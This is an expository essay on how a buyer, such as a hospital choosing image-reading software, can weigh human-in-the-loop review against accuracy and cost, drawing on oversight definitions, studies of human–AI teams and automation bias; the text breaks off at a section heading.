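# Weighing human-in-the-loop oversight against measured performance when choosing an AI system

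## The deployment choice and the meaning of "human in the loop"

An organisation that wants to buy an artificial intelligence (AI) system can usually choose among several, and it compares their accuracy, cost and speed using figures from tests and price lists. The systems also differ in whether a person reviews their decisions, which isn't expressed as a figure. One product may require a member of staff to approve each output before anything happens, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop", while another acts alone and staff read a monthly report.

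Human review before anyone acts on an output is the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes settings, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that this is the current default, though many expect people to move to a supervising role as confidence in the systems grows.

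So the buyer has a table with numbers in most columns and words in one. Comparing the numbers is routine, but there is no equally routine way to weigh "a doctor checks every case" against three percentage points of accuracy, and different methods can lead to different choices from the same table.

### What the figures measure

A performance metric is a number calculated from test results by a fixed rule. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of test cases in which the output matches the known right answer. A model that reads 940 of 1,000 images correctly has an accuracy of 94%. The figures for two products are comparable if both were given the same test, but they can measure different things if each vendor chose its own images.

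Metrics like this one mostly describe a model, but the organisation deploys a system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They often found the documents' definitions ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about the boundary between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure that combines them). A system is the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Similarly, under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model needs additions such as a user interface before it becomes a system.

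A deployed system also includes a workflow, which determines where each output goes next, and people who act on that output. Human review is part of this surrounding setup, so the same model, with the same 94% score, can run with or without a doctor reviewing its outputs.

A model can perform much better alone than as part of a larger system. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes smart glasses that tell blind children who is around them. The glasses combined a model that locates people in an image with a face-recognition model that had earlier scored above 90%. On realistic footage, in which people did not always face the camera, the whole system recognised 10% of them. Some of that drop must come from the harder images rather than from combining the models, and no human reviewer was involved. Still, a buyer who had seen only the face-recognition score would have expected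 the glasses to perform much better.

### Who acts, and when

A human in the loop, or reviewer, is a person who must approve, or can change, a system's output before it takes effect. For example, suppose software reads an X-ray and proposes "no fracture". The reviewer, in this case a doctor, looks at the image and the proposal, then confirms or corrects the finding before it enters the patient's record.

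Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) defines "human in the loop" strictly in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. The AI only recommends, and no decision goes ahead without an affirmative act by the human, such as a command to proceed. One example in the framework is Suade Labs, whose software produces regulatory reports for financial institutions. The firm kept a human in the loop because interpreting the results takes expert knowledge and a wrong report would cost its customers a good deal.

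A person *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes this from being *in* the loop by the person's causal role. With a person in the loop, the process yields no decision without their contribution. With a person on the loop, it yields decisions by default, though the person can prevent, modify or override them. A buyer can tell which arrangement a system uses by asking what happens when the reviewer is away. Cases wait if the reviewer is in the loop and go through if the reviewer is on it.

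Baum and Laux define "human in the loop" more narrowly than most people do. If software holds each finding for ten minutes so that a doctor can veto it, they would place the doctor on the loop, because the finding goes out whether or not anyone looks. Under the broader definition above, the doctor is in the loop because they can change every finding before it takes effect. The European Commission's expert group on AI took a similarly broad view in 2019. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, summarise the group's human in the loop as someone capable of intervening in every decision cycle of a system. The broad definition is workable for a purchase as long as the paperwork records whether the design requires approval or allows a veto, since only approval ensures that somebody acted in each case.

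Other organisations review decisions after they take effect. For example, a senior doctor might reread fifty of last week's findings. Baum and Laux count this as a delayed form of being on the loop: the check can lead to new settings or retraining that improve later decisions, but it comes too late to change the ones under review. The distinction depends on whether the review comes before a decision takes effect, not on how long the review is delayed. If the hospital holds a week's findings until a Friday review, the reviewer still sees each one before it takes effect. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, calls review that follows the operation "after-the-loop". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that periodic review will spread because it can keep up with software that carries out long tasks on its own.

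Under full automation, or "out of the loop", nobody oversees or can override individual decisions. PDPC's example is Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. No person could review them at that rate, and a poor match between driver and passenger does little or no harm to life. Grab still continually reviews the model's performance.

That last detail is a reason to use a wider term. Human oversight covers every arrangement by which people watch, correct or stop an AI system, including a human in the loop. Baum and Laux would object to this definition because they reserve "oversight" for the switch role, though they accept that one person can hold both roles at once. The purpose of oversight and how a buyer should specify it are separate questions.

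A single product can mix these arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. A buyer learns very little from hearing that the driver is "in the loop" without knowing which decisions the phrase refers to.

### A label with several meanings

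Vendors use "human in the loop" to mean different things, and the phrase's history helps explain why. Anderson and Fort traced it to control engineering in the 1950s, particularly missile-aiming systems. Engineers then treated the operator as a component, but an awkward one because people change their behaviour to suit the task. Two of these engineers, Birmingham and Taylor, wrote in 1954 that the operator's job should, where practicable, be mathematically no more complex than that of a simple amplifier. The idea that a human should catch the machine's mistakes also existed, but Birmingham and Taylor treated it as separate from being in the loop.

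By the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers were using "human in the loop" for people who train an algorithm. The term is still used this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists labelling data, validating outputs and making decisions as ways to be in the loop. A vendor whose staff labelled the training images could therefore use the phrase in good faith about a product that no one supervises.

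*Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for an AI that works autonomously and passes exceptions and low-confidence cases to a person. It uses "AI in the loop" when a human expert decides and the AI assists, a design that PDPC would call "human in the loop".

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase "human in the loop" does more harm than good. They compare its use to greenwashing because it makes a system look safe while hiding what the person actually does. They also see a legal motive for using it loosely. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so including a person in name only can keep those rights from applying. They advise asking whether the human takes part in training or in decisions, what effect that has, and whether any evidence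 supports the claimed effect. They want to drop the metaphor, but a buyer who disagrees can still ask a vendor these questions.

### Ten levels of automation

The idea that human involvement comes in degrees is almost as old as the phrase "human in the loop". Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a machine that does everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied the levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The move from level 5 to level 6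 is one of nine steps on the scale, but for Baum and Laux it is where the gate becomes a switch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, call the levels extremely influential but contentious, partly because they leave out how the person and the machine work together. Their guide for organisations uses three modes instead.

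### Why the column holds words

The presence of a reviewer is qualitative in the fairly narrow sense that it is a feature of the design, and designs differ in kind rather than in amount. An approval gate, for example, is a different kind of oversight from a monthly audit.

Some effects of having a human in the loop can be counted. A hospital can record how many cases a doctor sees, how many minutes each one takes, how often the doctor changes the output and how many of those changes were right. These numbers are useful, but none of them measures oversight itself. A doctor who opens every case for four seconds and clicks "approve" has a review rate of 100%, yet Baum and Laux say that such a person, though a necessary part of the process, is not an overseer.

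In decision analysis, which studies choices with conflicting aims, a criterion is one respect in which the buyer compares the options, such as accuracy, cost or oversight. A weight is the number that sets how much a criterion counts in a combined score.

Criteria also differ in the kind of scale they use. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured, so the step from €4 to €6 is as large as the step from €10 to €12. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, "none, some, full" ranks full review above some review and some above none, but it doesn't show which step is larger. Replacing the three words with 0, 1 and 2 adds the assumption that the steps are equal.

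### Three systems for one hospital

The following case and its figures are invented. A hospital wants software that reads medical images and has three offers.

| System | Model accuracy | Cost per case | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | €4 | None |
| B | 91% | €12 | A doctor decides every case |
| C | 92% | €6 | A doctor decides the fifth of cases that the model flags as uncertain |

All costs include staff time, so B's €12 already pays for the doctor.

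A is fully automated. B has a human in the loop for every image. C combines the two, so that out of 1,000 images, a doctor decides 200 and the software decides the other 800 alone. If C's model is wrong but confident, no doctor sees the case.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* contrasts narrow tools with general-purpose AI. A narrow tool does one well-defined job with a known accuracy, and it outputs a single score or category that a professional can judge against the wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis, and the paper argues that a reviewer can check that work properly only by giving up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The hospital's image readers are narrow tools, so "a doctor decides" has a reasonably clear meaning here. The last column would be harder to fill in for a system that drafts whole case reports.

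The accuracy column measures the models on their own. Over 1,000 images, A's model makes 60 errors, C's makes 80 and B's makes 90. The table doesn't show how many of those errors remain after a doctor has acted, or how many new ones the doctor adds. In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, medical regulators call for attention to the combined performance of human and model wherever a model has a human in the loop.

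A is the most accurate and the cheapest of the three systems, C is second on both measures, and B is last. The order is reversed for human review. A hospital that considered only accuracy and price would choose A. Any argument for B or C has to start from human review, and the argument for B would have to justify paying three times A's price for a less accurate model with a doctor reviewing its output.

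## What human oversight is for and how to specify it

Whether System B is worth €8 more per case than System A depends on what B's doctors are there to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) found in *Humans in the Loop* that even policymakers who want a human in the loop rarely state that person's role. Without a stated role, nobody can tell whether the person is improving anything.

Crootof and colleagues describe nine possible roles for a human in the loop, and some are not meant to improve decisions. A human may be there to slow a process down or to preserve a job. Others are "stand-ins", whose presence shows that somebody did something about the risk, whether or not the measure works. The researchers suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

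The hospital might want human oversight for six purposes: catching errors, handling cases unlike the training data, being able to stop the system, keeping doctors skilled, having someone answerable for the finding, and giving the patient someone who can hear them and change the outcome. The hospital needs to know whether it wants each of these for its results, which it can measure, or would want it even if the results were no better.

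### Errors, unusual cases, stopping and skills

Most buyers want a reviewer to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still terrible, but comparing error rates with and without a reviewer is the right kind of evidence for whether review catches errors.

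Error-checking seems valuable only for the errors it corrects. If B's doctors never improve a finding, their checking has not helped the patients. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take this view in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and judge oversight by how much risk it removes. The argument that checking shows patients somebody cared is about respect, which is a separate purpose of oversight.

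A reviewer can also do harm by overriding a correct output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes detecting errors from the more demanding goal of "synergy", in which the reviewer corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, and the two together can outperform the reviewer or the AI alone. Experiments on whether reviewers achieve this have had mixed results.

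Unusual cases are harder to test. In an example from Crootof and colleagues, a tool that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate. For the hospital, the unusual cases might be images from a new scanner. The hospital can build a test set from such images, but not from cases that nobody has thought of.

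Some people value individual attention for itself. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve "individual justice", the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) is more open to automated decisions. It proposes judging a data-driven rule by three factors: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. Binns's argument seems strong for a parole hearing but weak for an X-ray, because whether a bone is broken is a matter of fact, which a doctor establishes by generalising from thousands of earlier images.

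The ability to stop the system is worth having for the harm it prevents, even if nobody uses it for years. The hospital can run drills to see how long staff take to notice a fault and halt the software, and what happens to the waiting images. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues for valuing human control in itself, because people who hand high-stakes decisions to AI lose some of the dignity that comes from taking responsibility for themselves and their society. But that argument concerns who makes the decisions, which a stop button doesn't settle. System A can have a stop button without a reviewer in the loop, so the need to be able to stop the system doesn't automatically favor B.

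Skills can decline when software takes over a task, which researchers call "skill fade". A hospital can test for this by having its doctors read a set of images without the software every few months and comparing the scores. Susienka's argument also applies to skills, since people who stop making decisions become less able to make them. But a hospital mostly needs the skill for outages and for judging the model, and both are results. B doesn't guarantee them, because a doctor who always sees the model's finding first gets practice at agreeing with it. Under C, doctors decide only the images that are difficult for the model, and may lose their feel for ordinary ones.

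### Is a human decision worth having for itself?

Answerability has practical value because a named person can explain a finding, correct it and face consequences for carelessness. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop can legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what Elish and Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't control.

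*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human-in-the-loop set-ups often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns against scapegoating. In 2017, for example, the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The notice showing which station controlled the steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who developed or deployed the navigation system faced any known consequences.

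Arguably, patients still deserve a person to hold to account, even if an insurance fund would compensate them just as well. But naming someone who had no power to prevent the harm can be worse than naming no one, because it shields the people who could have prevented it. The hospital could also make a clinical director answerable for system A. To compare the systems on accountability, it can sample findings and check whether each one traces back to a person who had the means to change it.

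Of the purposes of human oversight, being heard by a person has the strongest claim to be valuable in itself. Susienka argues that someone denied coverage for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for them and tells them the decision. This would hold even if human experts agreed that the AI was right. In what Crootof and colleagues call the strong form of the dignity argument, a human touch makes a decision inherently more humane. In the weak form, the human matters for what they do, such as adding context or letting people contest a decision. The weak form is about results, which a hospital can measure by tracking how many patients object, how long they wait and how many findings change.

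In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looked for a general justification of a legal right to a human decision and didn't find one. Huq tested four possible justifications: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the lack of reasoned or individual consideration, and wider social effects. Huq instead offers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". Preferring human decisions can lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. Cox (2026) calls this line of reasoning the "Better Decision Argument", because it turns a claim to a human decision into a claim to a better one, whether a human or a machine makes it.

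Huq and Susienka disagree less than they seem to. Huq writes about decisions by the state and would keep machines out of morally charged judgments. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and concentrates on relationships such as doctor and patient. For the hospital, the morally significant tasks are mostly deciding what to do about a finding and telling the patient, and a doctor in a reading room who never meets the patient does little of either. So Susienka's argument, even if accepted, is a reason to protect the consultation, which the hospital can keep under A, B or C, but not much of a reason to choose B.

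The kind of human decision people want also matters. *The right to human decision* distinguishes between a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI in advance, and a right to exclude machines from some decisions entirely. A hospital using A could offer the first two by sending a doctor the images of patients who contest a decision or opt out.

### Counting each benefit once

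The hospital has to sort the purposes of oversight before it scores anything, or it may count the same benefit twice. B's 91% is the score of its model alone. Suppose the hospital tests B with its doctors and replaces that figure with joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right after the reviewer has acted. If the doctors remove ten more errors per 1,000 cases than they add, the figure rises by one percentage point. If the hospital then also gives B high marks for oversight because doctors catch errors, it counts those ten cases under both accuracy and oversight. When reviewers help, this double counting favours whichever system has more review, and it could make B win.

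The opposite mistake is to keep the 91% and count the doctors' time against B without giving B credit anywhere for the errors they catch.

Because the table already includes joint accuracy, the oversight criterion should cover only what joint accuracy doesn't measure. It should include unusual cases only to the extent that the test images left them out. It should also include the ability to stop the system and the preservation of human skills, because average accuracy is a poor guide to a bad week in which a software update breaks the model. Answerability and a chance for people to be heard can also count, provided that the system delivers more of them than A would with a named director and an appeals desk.

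Costs need the same care. The hospital shouldn't mark B down for being labour-intensive when the €12 already includes staff time.

A model may be right 94% of the time overall but much less often for one group of patients. If the hospital wants reviewers to correct this bias, it should compare error rates by group after review. It can treat the gap between groups as a separate criterion, but then it can't also raise the oversight score on the grounds that doctors correct bias.

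### From a label to a specification

Once the hospital knows why it wants a reviewer, it can ask whether the proposed arrangement could serve that purpose. According to Sterz and colleagues, effective oversight requires a person who has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls their own attention and actions, and intends to do the job properly. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who monitors what, with which tools and authority. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

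What the reviewer sees, and in what order, matters a great deal. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who sees a high risk score before forming a view becomes more likely to rate the defendant as high risk. Showing the output only after the reviewer has formed a view may prevent this, but it gives up much of the time saved. Explanations from the model may help, but they are a weaker substitute because a reviewer who reads only the model's account of an image cannot independently check it.

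It is easy to ask how much time reviewers spend on each case and to check that against the price. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, suggests setting a maximum workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight work.

The right to change an outcome is of little use if reviewers are put off using it. Those who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand, particularly if they can't easily explain their doubt. But the EDPS rightly wants organisations to record and analyse every override. One way to do this without discouraging overrides is to record agreement and disagreement in the same way, so that disagreeing takes no extra work. The EDPS also wants operators to have the authority to halt the whole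 system without risk of reprisal. Conflicting duties can discourage careful review too, as when a department head counts how many images a doctor reads per hour.

The main question about training is whether reviewers practise on known failures of this particular system. EDPS recommends such practice, and also recommends reassessing the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. It also suggests planting artificial errors to keep reviewers alert, which lets the hospital measure how many they catch.

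The last two items are when the reviewer acts and what the system records. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems such as a gradual decline in the model's performance, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A specification should assign each kind to someone, because a doctor working through single images would struggle to notice a slow decline.

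The following two arrangements are invented. A vendor could sell either as "human in the loop", since in both a doctor can at least stop a finding before it takes effect.

| Item | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctor sees | Image and patient history first; the model's finding only after the doctor has entered their own | The model's finding and its explanation; the image is a click away |
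| Time per case | Four minutes, with a limit on cases per shift | Ten seconds, with no limit |
| Power to change the outcome | Can correct any finding and halt the system | Can block a finding, but can't correct it or halt the system |
| Personal cost of disagreeing | Same number of clicks as agreeing | A written justification, and a blocking rate that counts in the doctor's appraisal |
| Training | Two days on the model's known errors, repeated after updates | A short video about the screen |
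| When the doctor acts | The finding waits for the doctor's decision | The finding goes out after ten minutes unless the doctor blocks it |
| What the system records | Both readings, the final finding and the time taken | The final finding and the doctor's name |

Arrangement 2 does little more than provide someone to blame. The price can help distinguish it from arrangement 1. If a doctor costs €120 an hour, the four minutes in arrangement 1 cost €8 and the ten seconds in arrangement 2 cost about €0.33. B's price of €12 per case is plausible for arrangement 1 but would be hard to explain for arrangement 2.

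### What overseers need and affected people want

An oversight specification can seem sound and still describe a job that people do badly or hate. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology, oversee an AI system that marked student tests. They worked in four groups of three, and each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants had 20 minutes to check the marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds per answer. In the second, they designed a better interface on paper.

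Most participants started by re-marking every test and comparing the results. They found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Afterwards they asked for four things: a clear idea of their role, insight into what the AI does well and badly, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. One participant who set out to stop students from failing because of an AI error had a better time than the rest.

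Their designs don't fit the view that oversight means approving each case. All four groups sorted or grouped the tests so they could concentrate on the important ones, and two left out an accept-or-reject decision for individual tests because it drew them back into marking. Under PDPC's strict definition, those two designs would not count as human-in-the-loop. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, which is roughly how C works.

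The study had only twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, so the hospital can't use it to predict how radiologists will feel. It examined how people experienced overseeing an AI and did not measure how many errors they caught. What overseers enjoy may differ from what makes them effective. For example, some participants wanted the AI to look and act like a colleague, which Faas and colleagues warn could lead to bias and over-reliance.

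People affected by AI decisions seem to want something else from a human role. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, ran five three-hour workshops with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a choice much like the hospital's, participants compared three systems for situations such as stroke diagnosis, job screening and credit scoring. The systems differed mainly in accuracy and in explainability, appeal or oversight. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks and largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They felt the lack of "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system.

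The scenarios were hypothetical, and the workshops took place in late 2019, before most people had talked to a chatbot, so fewer people may now see AI as a rigid rule-follower. Woodruff and colleagues didn't publish the votes because the voting procedure varied between workshops. They cite earlier British citizens' juries, in which accuracy outweighed explainability in healthcare but not in the other situations presented. In survey work cited by Crootof and colleagues, Martin and Waldman found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI took part in it, but that where the data came from mattered far more to them.

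The doctor in Arrangement 1 provides a second check and can correct any finding, but the arrangement doesn't provide negotiability, because a patient who thinks a finding is wrong has no way to reach that doctor. If the hospital cares about negotiability, it should add a line to the specification saying whom the patient can contact, whether that person can change the finding, and how soon they must reply.

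## Measuring the model and the reviewer together

The accuracies in the hospital's table don't include the effect of the doctors who review cases under B and C. The most direct way to include it is to test each system with its reviewers, as the hospital would run it, and report their joint accuracy.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can correct an output that was wrong, which removes an error, or change one that was right, which adds an error. Three numbers determine the result:

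- *e* is the model's error rate.
- *c* is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of the model's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

The model is wrong in a share *e* of all cases, and the reviewer leaves 1 − *c* of those errors in place. The model is right in the other 1 − *e* of cases, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of them. Adding the two gives

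final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and joint accuracy is 1 minus this. Review raises accuracy only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means that

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose *f* is 2%, meaning the reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. If the model is 91% accurate, the reviewer must catch more than 20% of its errors for the review to help. At 94% accuracy the threshold rises to 31%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly override. Above about 98% accuracy, even a reviewer who catches every error makes the results worse. To improve on a 99% accurate model, a reviewer who catches half of its errors must wrongly override fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs.

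A doctor's *c* and *f* can change. A more suspicious doctor changes more outputs, which probably raises both. *c* can also fall as the model improves, because the remaining errors may be on harder images that doctors misread too. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats this overlap between what the human and the AI know as something a developer can change. Training the AI to supply what the human lacks can make the pair more accurate even if the AI itself gets no better. The paper's deployment advice, which is similar to the break-even condition, is to withhold the AI's output when the AI is weak, show it when the AI is moderately strong, and automate once the AI is strong enough.

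### The three systems with their doctors

Suppose the hospital's doctors catch half of the errors they see and wrongly override 2% of correct outputs. For C, the hospital also needs to know where the errors are. Suppose half of the errors fall among the 200 cases in every 1,000 that the model flags as uncertain.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model errors | Errors removed | Errors added | Final errors | Joint accuracy |
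|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no review | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 94% |
| B, every case reviewed | 90 | 45 | 18.2 | 63.2 | 93.68% |
| C, flagged cases reviewed | 80 | 20 | 3.2 | 63.2 | 93.68% |
| A, if doctors reviewed every case | 60 | 30 | 18.8 | 48.8 | 95.12% |

B and C are equally accurate, and both are slightly less accurate than A. B's doctors remove more than twice as many errors as C's, but they also review 910 correct outputs that they could wrongly change, while C's doctors review only 160. One in five of C's flagged cases is wrong, so a doctor needs to catch only 8% of the errors there to fix as many as they introduce.

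The last row shows that the same doctors would do more good working with A's model, although that combination is not on offer. Before paying for a weaker model because it comes with a reviewer, a buyer should ask whether it can add review to the better one. This may not be possible, for example if A's software cannot hold a finding until a doctor has seen it. If A's errors are harder to spot, the doctors would catch fewer than half of them, but they would still help as long as they caught more than 31%.

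A might not need a doctor to review every case. If it could flag a fifth of its cases for review, and those contained half of its errors, joint accuracy would be 95.16%, slightly higher than with full review. The other 800 cases would contain only 30 errors, and a doctor reviewing them would have to catch 51% of those errors to make up for wrongly overriding correct answers.

These rankings depend on how well the reviewers perform, and the numbers used here are invented. A real hospital would have to measure its own. B would match A if its doctors caught 54% of errors instead of 50%, or if they overrode 1.6% of correct outputs instead of 2%.

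### Evidence across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in all. To combine results from different tasks, the paper used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

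The combinations of people and AI did substantially better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). A hospital that could run the software by itself needs the second comparison, but a vendor who reports that doctors improve with its software is reporting the first.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, in both of which the AI was 73% accurate. People sorting bird images scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also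 good at telling when to trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate today's models. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, compiled by an automated pipeline of AI agents (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less data. That shortfall shrank to −0.20 when the team left out experiments with outlying results. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work, which is mildly encouraging for C, but the team treats that finding as exploratory, and the 2024 review had found no significant effect of dividing the work.

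The studies varied enormously, from hotel reviews to X-rays, so a hospital can't use their average to predict what its own doctors will do. The pooled figure may also be too pessimistic. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 review to see whether participants had any chance to learn, and found that mostly they had none. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right, so they had no way to find out when the AI was unreliable.

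Ten of the 74 papers reported experiments with feedback, and their combinations did slightly better than the better partner (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 in the rest. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its outputs, with 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No experiment deliberately varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may differ in other ways. Still, the finding suggests an easy way to improve B. When a later scan or an operation settles what an image showed, the hospital can send the answer to the doctor who reviewed it.

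### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The closest evidence to the hospital's case comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays, with and without the AI's predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. They took the averaged judgment of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer for each case.

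The AI, a 2019 design, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, and it slowed the radiologists by about 4%. Their estimates did move towards the AI's, but this helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that account for this. First, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. Second, they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. If a shadow misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist takes the AI's agreement as confirmation. In the researchers' model, AI help would still be beneficial if radiologists made only the first mistake, but the second means that the help can make a diagnosis worse.

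Clinical history improved the diagnoses by about 4%. The AI wasn't given the history, so the doctors had information it lacked. This is a reason to give B's reviewers the patient's notes as well as the image.

The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given how these radiologists behaved. They found that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction. This supports C's division of labour. But C sends doctors exactly the cases in which its model's predictions are uncertain, and uncertain predictions were the harmful ones, so its doctors might do better if they didn't see the model's finding.

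The hospital may struggle to pick reviewers who work well with AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of AI help varied a lot among 140 radiologists. Years of experience, specialising in chest images and familiarity with AI tools all failed to predict the effect, and unaided skill was a poor predictor. The AI's own accuracy did matter, because its errors made the radiologists less accurate.

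### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It lowers *c* in the formula because the reviewer lets wrong outputs through.

The clearest medical estimate comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

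The figures for wrong suggestions are direct estimates of *c*. An inexperienced reader who catches 20% of errors would add nothing to B's model, even with a wrongful override rate of only 2%. But the suggestions in this experiment were wrong far more often than those of any product the hospital would buy, and the researchers chose them to mislead, so the effect may not be the same size in a working hospital.

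*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real patients' heart tracings in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made the opposite mistake and gave the AI too little weight. The two findings are compatible, because a person who is bad at telling when an AI is right can defer to it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows this with 122 difficult test items, of which the AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy from 44% to 61% on the items it got right. Their accuracy on the items it got wrong went from 19% to 25%,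 which was not a meaningful gain. So these people corrected about a quarter of the AI's errors and replaced about four in ten of its correct answers with wrong ones. The formula then gives a joint accuracy of 38%, almost exactly what the AI scored alone.

### Doctors and a failing model

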